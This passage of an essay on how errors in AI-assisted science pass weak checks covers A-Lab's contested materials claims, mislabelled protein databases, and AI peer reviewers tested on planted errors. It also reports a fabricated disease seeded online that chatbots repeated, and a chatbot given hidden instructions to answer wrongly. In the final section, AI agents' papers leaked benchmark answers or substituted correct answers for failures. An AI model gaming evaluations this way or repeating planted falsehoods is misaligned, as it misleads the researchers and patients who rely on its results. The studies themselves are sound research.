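Zakharova goes further than Ortmann, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions can count as scientific knowledge despite being opaque, if they are properly integrated into the collective work of science. Song (2026) likewise attributes AlphaFold's reliability to its ties with other scientific products and communities. These ties are strong in protein science, which already had decades of laboratory structures and an established prediction contest when AlphaFold2 arrived. Few new AI systems will have similar ties. Outsiders also need access to a system to test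 it properly, and *Scientific slop* notes that the developer of AlphaFold 3 released its code only after pressure from researchers.

### Knowledge without understanding

*Starting at Go* describes AlphaFold as "Kepler not Newton". Kepler's laws accurately predicted the planets' orbits, but Newton found the principles behind them. In October 2026, Heidari and Mohseni made a similar distinction in reply to Ortmann. They grant that established reliability may be enough for knowledge, but say it is not enough for understanding, which they consider an aim of science in its own right.

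Heidari and Mohseni separate *verified* findings, which have passed an accepted check, from *understood* ones, which people can also explain, defend and challenge. People can use a finding that is only verified. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. But Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to state in their papers whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds, and whether an argument relies on a result that nobody can explain.

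Understanding also helps with checking. Astronomers came to look for Neptune because Newton's theory, unlike Kepler's laws alone, predicts that planets pull one another off course. Similarly, a chemist who knew why F protects a molecule could work out which molecules it should fail to protect, and heat one of them to check.

How much a model's opacity matters depends on what scientists use the model for. Ratti argues that biologists lack control over an opaque model if they want it to explain how a cancer develops, because they cannot match its parts to genes and processes in the cell. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare its output with clinical and laboratory measures, and the opacity does little harm. Ratti adds that the tools can influence the purpose, since scientists who have a model that predicts well but explains little may start to put prediction ahead of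 explanation.

### Opaque hypotheses tested by other means

Scientists can use an opaque system without trusting it much. In a second paper, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede argues that opacity does no harm if scientists treat an AI output only as a lead and then justify the resulting hypothesis "by means distinct from those used to produce it".

In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its algebraic ones. They trained a network to predict an algebraic number called the signature from a knot's geometry, and it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This suggested that the connection existed. The network's predictions depended mostly on three of the geometric quantities, so the mathematicians combined these into a new one and proposed a formula. They found counterexamples, corrected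 the formula and proved the corrected version. The proof does not mention the network, and its validity does not depend on whether the network was reliable.

The other example concerns where aftershocks occur after a large earthquake. Researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing theory scored 0.583, and a neural network scored 0.85. By comparing the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, the researchers found that three measures of stress in the rock, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede points out that the improved theory is judged by how well it explains and predicts aftershocks, regardless of what happens inside the network. Other researchers could also test the original result, and in 2019 two of them reported that a model with only two adjustable numbers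 predicted aftershocks as well as the network.

Duede and Ortmann seem to disagree about how far scientists can rely on an opaque system, but both their accounts require data that the system did not supply. The structures in CASP came from laboratories and the earthquake records from seismologists. In the knot case, a proof took the place of such data. In the heat laboratory, the system may have chosen the compounds, read the furnace, filled in the table and then proposed the rule. If the chemist tests the rule against that table, she is not using distinct means in Duede's sense. She is not establishing reliability in Ortmann's sense either, because an error in the system's readings could affect both the rule and the table.

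### What is left without outside data

Astronomers who make images of black holes face a version of this problem. According to Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but they provide so few measurements that many different images fit the data. Imaging programs have to add assumptions to choose among them. Machine learning could speed up the work, which is years behind. An image published in 2024 used observations from 2018. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. They see little need to make the methods explainable where such checks exist.

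They find a more serious problem in the simulations that some of these methods rely on. The simulations describe hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, and astronomers do not fully understand why the simulations succeed or fail. A network trained on them can reproduce their mistakes, and testing it on more simulations of the same kind would show only how well it had learned them. A better explanation of the network would not help much either, because the mistakes were in the simulations before training began.

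Without outside data, the chemist can still look for failures. She can ask for several versions of the model and see whether they disagree, or change a detail that should not matter and see whether the answer changes. Like Regnault, she may be able to rule out a bad instrument this way, but she cannot show that an instrument that passes is right. She can also consider how the system has done on similar problems where outside data exist, though this evidence gets weaker the less the new compounds resemble the old ones.

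*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes that people should normally defer to an AI system that has proved more reliable than they are, but should hold back when the claim lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when there are signs of systematic error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system probably did not consider. The first condition applies if nobody has tested the heat laboratory on compounds like X. If the chemist remembers compound Y charring at 200 degrees and the report does not mention it, the fourth condition applies too.

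Under Lange's rule, she can still treat the prediction as one reason among others for thinking that X will survive, and it may be a good enough reason to spend a day making some X and putting it in her own furnace.

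## Errors that spread because their premises looked checked

The chemist could make some X and heat it in a day, but scientists often skip such tests because a premise seems to have passed one already. Sometimes the earlier test was weaker than it looked. This has happened at a real laboratory much like the invented one, in the databases biologists use to identify proteins, in medical answers from chatbots, and in published economics.

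### How A-Lab judged its own results

A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and that they had made two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, for a total of 43.

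The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures, many of them known only from calculations. The team picked entries that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so and that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were missing from the main catalogue of structures found by experiment. They then removed any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air. The final targets were compounds whose ingredients the team could easily get.

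A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at certain angles, so the pattern of peaks roughly identifies the crystal.

A neural network compared the peaks with reference patterns and estimated which compounds the powder contained. Another program then performed a Rietveld refinement, calculating the pattern those compounds should produce and adjusting details such as the spacing of the atoms to fit the measured pattern as closely as possible. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the powder, A-Lab stopped working on it; otherwise, it tried another recipe.

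Everything that followed, from the choice of the next recipe to the count of 41, depended on the software's analysis of each powder's contents. The 41 included seven partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. The analysis had passed a real check, since unreacted ingredients produce different peaks from the target and A-Lab did record failures.

However, the team gave A-Lab no experimental patterns for the targets, so the software checked powders against patterns simulated from the same computed structures that had made the compounds look promising. It could identify a powder that resembled the prediction, but it was poorly suited to distinguish the target from a different compound with almost the same pattern.

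### What the critics found

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected to the analysis. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their team to examine all 43 products. They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none was new.

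Their main objection concerned disorder. A-Lab was aiming for structures in which each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random, as metals do in an alloy. Leeman's team found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, rather than the ordered versions the database had predicted.

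X-rays can sometimes distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. In the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak and fitted a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. But for a target made of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. A good fit was therefore no reason to prefer the new ordered compound to the known disordered one, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

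A-Lab's team had classed 36 of the 43 products as full successes and the rest as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36:

- In 24 cases there was no evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted.
- In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted so badly that it could not support any conclusion.
- In 8 cases the team had replaced the predicted structure with a different version before fitting it.
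- In 3 cases the identification was right but the compound was already in the catalogue.

They also criticized the strategy of looking for evidence that the target was present without properly testing whether known compounds could explain the same pattern. For their own analysis, they had to reconstruct the measurements from published images, which lowered the quality of the data, and they did not claim that their fits were definitive.

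Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, said in Chemistry World (2024) that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that the AI had not accounted for the fact that one element can replace another in a crystal, and so had treated each change in composition as a new compound.

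### The correction and the word "novel"

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that they re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, and that reviewers checked this work. The other four are inconclusive because X-rays alone cannot distinguish the target from other known compounds. The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had mistakenly included in the training data. The official result is now 36 of 57 targets (63%), down from 41 of 58 (71%).

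Most of the identifications held up, but this contradicts the critics less than it seems to. The amended paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a target as made even if the powder contains a partly disordered version of it. The critics wanted proof of the predicted order, because without it the product may be a known compound. It is useful to know that an automated laboratory could usually make something with the right composition and basic structure, and that its software could usually recognize it, but this does not amount to 41 discoveries.

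The two sides still disagree about particular compounds, and the re-analysis could not settle all of these disputes because it used the original X-ray data. Tin and antimony atoms have nearly the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and even a careful reading of the pattern reveals little about which atom is where. A different kind of measurement might be able to tell them apart.

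The correction also says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The word no longer appears in the title, and the amended paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. Readers in 2023 had good reason to take the word in its usual sense, and anyone who then reasoned about how fast AI can discover materials started from a false premise, even if every powder contained what A-Lab reported.

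The database label "theoretical" made this mistake easy. In November 2026, a group at the University of Florida nearly made the same mistake. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or close to it. They had removed known compounds mainly by using the databases' labels. Only a later, more thorough literature search showed that other chemists had already reported three of the compounds they made. One of these, YSnCu, was already in the experimental catalogue, but the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical".

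Most of the 34 did not form as predicted, and ten turned out to be disordered versions of the target. Three were previously unreported compounds with a structure that at least one database had predicted to be stable. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted metals with an electric arc, whereas A-Lab mostly baked oxides and phosphates, so their results do not directly estimate how well A-Lab should have done. Success also varies a lot with the choice of targets. Their paper cites an earlier group that stayed within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it tried.

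Some of A-Lab's team have since changed how the software reports its results. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, accept that several combinations of compounds can often explain one X-ray pattern. Their program searches for all the combinations that fit well, including mixtures of only known compounds, and ranks them. If several fit, it takes a person or a measurement from another instrument to decide between them.

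### Labels copied from other labels

A-Lab took new measurements of every powder, but most labels in protein databases are assigned without any measurement of the protein itself. Sequencing a genome is quick, while finding out by experiment what a single protein does can take months or years. Software therefore compares each new protein with those already in the database and copies the label of a close match, since proteins with similar sequences often do the same job. It may later copy that label again to another protein that matches this one.

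After several rounds of copying, a database can contain hundreds of similar proteins with the same label. These labels may all come from one experiment on a distant relative, or from one mistake, so their apparent agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct. Each copy also adds uncertainty, as each premise does in an argument.

Schnoes and colleagues measured the problem in *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009). They took 37 enzyme families that had been closely studied in experiments and checked the labels in four databases against what was known about each family, for instance by looking for the amino acids that a reaction requires. They found almost no errors for most families in Swiss-Prot, where curators review the entries by hand. In the other three databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups that contain these families. For ten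 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong.

Most of the errors were overpredictions, in which a protein belonged to the broad group but its label named a specific reaction without good evidence. In the database that Schnoes and colleagues followed over time, the share of wrong labels rose between 1993 and 2005.

Those figures are old and come from families chosen because they were well studied, so they are not an estimate of the error rate in protein databases today. But the problem persisted in 2021, when Rembeza and Engqvist tested 122 representative proteins from one class of enzymes in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the proteins in that class were mislabeled.

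Developers now train neural networks on these databases. In 2023 Gi Bae Kim and colleagues introduced DeepECtransformer, which uses an enzyme's sequence to predict the reaction it catalyses. They trained it on about 22 million enzymes. Swiss-Prot contains fewer than 600,000 proteins, so most of the training labels must have come from automatic annotation. The network predicted reactions for 464 *E. coli* genes that had no reaction label. The team tested three of these predictions in the laboratory and detected the expected activity each time.

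Valérie de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues later checked more than 450 of the predictions individually against the literature and other evidence about the genes. They found that 135 were not new, because the protein database UniProt already listed them. Another 148 were suspiciously repetitive, with the same narrow function predicted for as many as 12 different genes. One prediction was for an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* does not produce.

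Even one of the three laboratory successes was doubtful. The network had predicted that a protein called YciO does the same job as a related protein, TsaC. But *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has YciO, so YciO evidently does not do that job in the cell. The activity Kim's team had measured was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. Their experiment fairly tested whether YciO can catalyse the reaction at all, but testing the claim about its role in the bacterium required a different experiment, and other biologists had done the relevant work years earlier.

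It took people who knew these genes well to notice this. If nobody had, the predictions could have entered a database as labels and become training data for the next model.

### A disease invented to test chatbots

Bixonimania is an eye condition that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented it with her team. In March 2024 she published two blog posts that described it as a darkening of the skin around the eyes caused by blue light. Fake papers about it followed on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

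According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania as a possible cause to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids in 2025. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) also names Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. The OECD source is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and an AI system wrote its summary. These examples don't show how often chatbots gave such answers, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days.

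The false premise also reached the scientific literature when a peer-reviewed medical journal published an article that cited the fake research as genuine. The citation alone does not show whether the article's authors learned of the disease from a chatbot or found the preprint themselves. Either way, the journal's review did not catch the error, and a later reader would find bixonimania in a reviewed source.

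Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had mentioned the disease in several kinds of sources to make it seem credible to AI systems. She was surprised that the preprints had so much influence. She compares preprints to tabloids, because anything can end up there, and had doubted they would get into the models at all.

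A patient who got the same answer from three chatbots would have gained very little extra evidence, because the blog posts and papers about bixonimania all came from one team. Opening the papers would have helped much more, because it was "painfully obvious", according to Smithsonian, that the information was wrong. That made bixonimania easier to check than A-Lab's X-ray patterns, which only a specialist could fault. Its inventor could also tell everyone that it was false, but nobody is in that position when a model makes a mistake about a real disease.

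### Code that gives the same wrong answer twice

Many economics and political science journals have a more formal check, asking authors to publish their data and code so that others can rerun the analysis. Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined how much this proves in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). Independent teams reanalyzed 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share their materials.

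The teams could reproduce the published results in 85% of cases, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, World Bank, 2026) reports substantive errors in 26 of the 110 studies. Some datasets contained many duplicated observations. In others, the code mislabelled who had received the treatment under study for many or even all observations. Some authors had used a different statistical model from the one they described.

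Rerunning the code does not catch such errors, because the same code run on the same data will normally produce the same numbers. Suppose the program that builds the chemist's table of forty compounds accidentally duplicates ten rows. The laboratory has tested only thirty compounds, but the program will count forty every time she runs it.

A rerun can still expose a missing file, a mistyped result or a number changed by hand. Singh and colleagues report that only one in five of the packages their team checks can be reproduced as submitted. A successful rerun is good evidence that a published number came from the published code, but weak evidence that the code calculated what the authors meant it to.

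To find the other errors, someone has to read the code or write it again. Brodeur's teams made 23 attempts to redo an analysis in different statistical software, and found major differences in three cases and minor ones in ten. Redoing an analysis this way is a stronger check because a second programmer would have to make the same mistake to get the same wrong answer. But it can't catch mistakes made in producing the shared data. Only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code used to clean them, which is one reason Brodeur and colleagues think they missed some errors.

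Many of the errors the teams found made little difference. When the teams repeated the analyses with other reasonable choices, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its original size. Only three studies lost all their significant results. But these studies came from well-regarded journals with strict rules, so papers in other journals would probably do worse.

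People must have written nearly all of this code, given the dates. AI agents write much more of it now, and they are good at getting code to run. Singh and colleagues describe a test of econometric tasks in which the share of correct results rose from 79% to 97% when agents could run and revise their own code. In every remaining failure, the code ran and returned wrong numbers. By running the code, the agents had filtered out the errors that cause a crash or an obviously strange result, and left the rest. The fact that code runs is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct if an agent has already revised it until it ran.

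AI systems can also do much of the checking. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied an AI system to 4,452 published packages, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial, so the figure does not show how many articles reached wrong conclusions.

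### What the checks had tested

In all four cases, people relied on a claim slightly different from the one that had passed a check. An X-ray fit showed that a target material could explain the measured pattern, and readers concluded that A-Lab had discovered a new material. A close match between two sequences showed that the proteins were related, and the database recorded that they had the same function. The preprint server showed only that somebody had uploaded a paper about bixonimania. The economists' code produced the published numbers, but that didn't show that the numbers measured the effect of a policy.

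The cases differ in how much AI contributed to the error. A-Lab's software produced the doubtful readings, though people chose the word "novel". The chatbots passed on a falsehood that people had planted, and the economists made their mistakes largely without AI. The errors also differ in how hard they are to remove. *Nature* could correct one paper, but a wrong protein label may have hundreds of copies, and correcting the original does not fix the copies unless someone has recorded which labels came from it.

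*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI research systems keep such records as they work. Each claim would have its own entry, linked to its evidence and to the person or system that accepted it. A claim of novelty, for example, could link to the sample, the X-ray pattern, the database entry and the rule for deciding what counts as new. With such a record, A-Lab's readers could have seen in 2023 that "novel" depended partly on a database label. They would still have had to search the literature to find out whether the label was right.

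## How well people and AI reviewers catch errors

Records like those Yin and colleagues propose would let a reader trace a claim back to its evidence, but someone still has to check the claim and notice any errors. That may be the person deciding what to believe, or another AI system that reviews the work first. Researchers have tested both by giving them material with known errors.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

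In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do when an AI assistant gives them a wrong answer. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered short reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

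Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey and were free to reject its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It added a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% versus 65%), even though the chatbot was wrong half the time.

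Across all three experiments, with 9,593 answers, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected its answer but still got the question wrong the other 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender".

The 73.2% overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting answer without help. The random assignment allows a better estimate. In the first experiment, the faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, but people consulted it on only 53% of those questions. If it affected only the people who consulted it, about 27% of consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one. By the same reasoning, about 46% of consultations with a correct chatbot turned a wrong answer into a right one.

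People did worse with a 30-second time limit, adopting about 80% of the wrong answers they received. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They adopted 57.9% of the wrong answers and correctly overruled 37.1%. Shaw and Nave tested the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped more. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, while people who scored higher on an intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to.

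The participants were not experts judging work in their own field, so the figures do not estimate how often scientists accept faulty AI reasoning. Unlike the chemist, though, they could find the mistake using only the information in the question. The experimenters also knew the answers and could easily give feedback, whereas someone would have to heat compound X to give the chemist the same feedback.

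### What a label does to an argument

People may be stricter when they have to judge an argument than when they have asked for an answer. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 comments on news articles to 505 people in the United States. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization, and participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. The researchers told four groups that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, respectively, and told a fifth group nothing about who wrote them. People had actually written all the comments with help from AI.

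| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The label did not clearly affect ratings of comments without a fallacy, which averaged 3.84. Compared with no label, the AI label hardly changed ratings of comments with a fallacy, but both labels that put the human first made people more lenient. Participants in those two groups also finished about three minutes sooner on average. Three language models that rated the same comments gave similar scores regardless of the label.

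This supports the worry about DocBot, the hypothetical hospital tool whose diagnoses seem more trustworthy once a doctor has approved them. The chemist's colleagues would probably assume that a report with her name on it was the work of a human with AI assistance, a label that Nahar and colleagues' participants understood to mean a human's ideas polished by AI. In the heat laboratory, the AI supplied the ideas and the data and the chemist only read them through, so "AI with human assistance" would be more accurate and might also lead people to read the report more carefully. However, news comments are very different from chemistry, and readers can see a fallacy in the text itself.

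### Whether people should step aside

Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the AI's advice most often when following it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that people who know they misjudge difficulty should commit in advance to following the AI, and that if they don't, others may make that commitment for them.

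The argument is good when the system has proved more accurate than the person on the same kind of case. Odysseus knew about the Sirens before he sailed, but the chemist doesn't know how well the system predicts the behaviour of unfamiliar compounds. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, someone who always followed the chatbot would have got about half the questions right, hardly more than people did alone. A person who always defers also has no occasion to notice when a reliable system starts to fail.

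Even if people misjudge which cases are hard, they can choose which ones to check at random. Suppose the laboratory predicts that 1,000 compounds will survive heating, and 10% of the predictions are wrong. If the chemist picks 20 of the compounds at random and heats them, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one compound that fails, however badly she judges difficulty. Himmelreich claims only that people should be out of the loop in some situations, and a long run of random checks without finding a failure would help to show which situations those are.

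### Explanations that a person can verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed the evidence in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) and found that an AI system's explanations often fail to help people decide when to follow it. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, so even a clear account of the system's reasoning may not help. They also think that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

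Anyone can check an AI's claim that a maze has a way out if the AI draws the route. An AI can support a claim that a scan shows cancer by highlighting the part of the image that influenced it most, but the doctor still has to work out whether that part is cancer. The chemist has the same difficulty with a statement such as "F makes the molecule more rigid". It may be true, and it explains why X might survive, but she can't tell from it whether X will. A link to the furnace log would be more useful, because she could compare the log with the table and might find the 20 compounds that decomposed.

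People may accept a wrong answer even when they could have checked it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can add that to the bat's $1.10, get $1.20 and reject the answer. Shaw and Nave's participants could have done similar sums, but most of those who received a wrong answer accepted it.

Another AI system can do some of the tedious work of verification if it has the right material. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system that keeps a trace of its work, along with audit agents that search such traces for errors. In one test, researchers corrupted claims in reports by three systems and had GPT-5.6-Sol look for the errors. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Without the traces, its score fell to 0.27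 on DiscoveryAgent's reports, 0.14 on Kosmos's and 0.32 on a coding agent's. In another test, scientists checking a flawed report did better with an audit agent that could search the trace than with the code alone. Both tests measure how well the agents find errors in a trace. If the trace faithfully records a bad measurement, an audit agent may be unable to detect the problem.

### 357 planted errors

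Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in real papers. In a 2008 study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of several papers and sent the papers to reviewers for a medical journal. On average, the reviewers reported about three or fewer of the nine errors in each paper.

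Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a test of this kind on AI systems. They used language models to plant 357 errors of four types in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Citation errors misreported what another paper had found. Numerical errors included percentages that added up to more than 100, and mathematical errors included flipped signs. The "general" errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper.

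The team tested twelve reviewing systems, including its own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and has to open the cited papers and check calculations with software. The ordinary models got either one sentence asking for a referee report or a 978-line set of instructions. The table shows the percentage of errors that nine of the systems caught, listing astrophysics first and machine learning second.

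| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
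| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / – | 53 / – | 50 / – | 51 / – | 41 / – |

Two small models trained for reviewing or error detection caught less than 3% of the errors, while the three best systems caught 57% to 73% of even the subtle ones. Differences of a few percentage points mean little because there were only about 45 errors of each type in each field. The models are several months old, and newer ones would probably do better.

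Depending on the model and prompt, "an AI reviewed it" could mean that the system would have caught as few as one error in nine or as many as four in five. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, caught more errors with the long prompt than with the short one, by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. In the astrophysics runs, it wrote 21 longer scripts to check the papers when it had the long prompt and none when it had the short one.

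Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to catch because a reviewer usually had to look outside the paper. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which had to open them, caught 47% of these errors, and the next best system caught 27%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, opening the papers gave no clear advantage.

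All the errors were of a kind a reviewer could find by comparing a statement with the rest of the paper, a cited source, or the rules of mathematics. The scores therefore don't indicate whether a reviewer would notice a consistent error in the measurements, such as one caused by a furnace thermometer that always read 50 degrees too high.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on papers without planted errors were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an AI reviewer's objection is not enough reason on its own to reject a proof. These figures depend partly on AI judges. For detection, the team compared the judges' verdicts with a human's on only one paper.

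### Errors of omission

The 20 missing failures in the heat report are an omission, and omissions are especially hard for AI reviewers to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that some might be unreported.

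Combining reviewers seems to work better here than taking a vote among models, because only one reviewer has to find an error. But all eleven systems in Litvak's results missed the same seven errors out of 100. If every error had been equally hard and the systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500.

Combining the eleven systems also produces a lot to read. They made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were right. An editor who wanted all 93 catches would have to find them among comments on the papers' original flaws, matters of taste and mistaken objections.

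### The society of 936 agents

A reviewer that can run an experiment's code can do more than comment on the paper. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, in which 936 AI agents did research for twelve weeks. People in 35 laboratories provided the computers, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed one another's work. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) reports that they also exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

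Most of the experiments involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Some agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing. The agents reported many failures too, and only 22.6% of the studies found support for their main hypothesis.

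In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. When the referees stopped working because their credit had run out, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself and within 15 minutes had found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, and another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. The third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

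Referees that read only the text did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The objection therefore had a likelihood ratio of 11/10, or 1.1, and gave an editor almost no information about whether a draft was still hiding the problem. Sixteen pairs of drafts is a small sample, but all 21 text-only judge setups tested in the study also failed a simple check that used text with the words scrambled.

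Testing the criticisms on data was far more informative. An agent acting as guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Before anyone ran the scripts, an author had no good way to know which half of the major criticisms mattered, and might have dismissed a minor one that overturned the conclusion.

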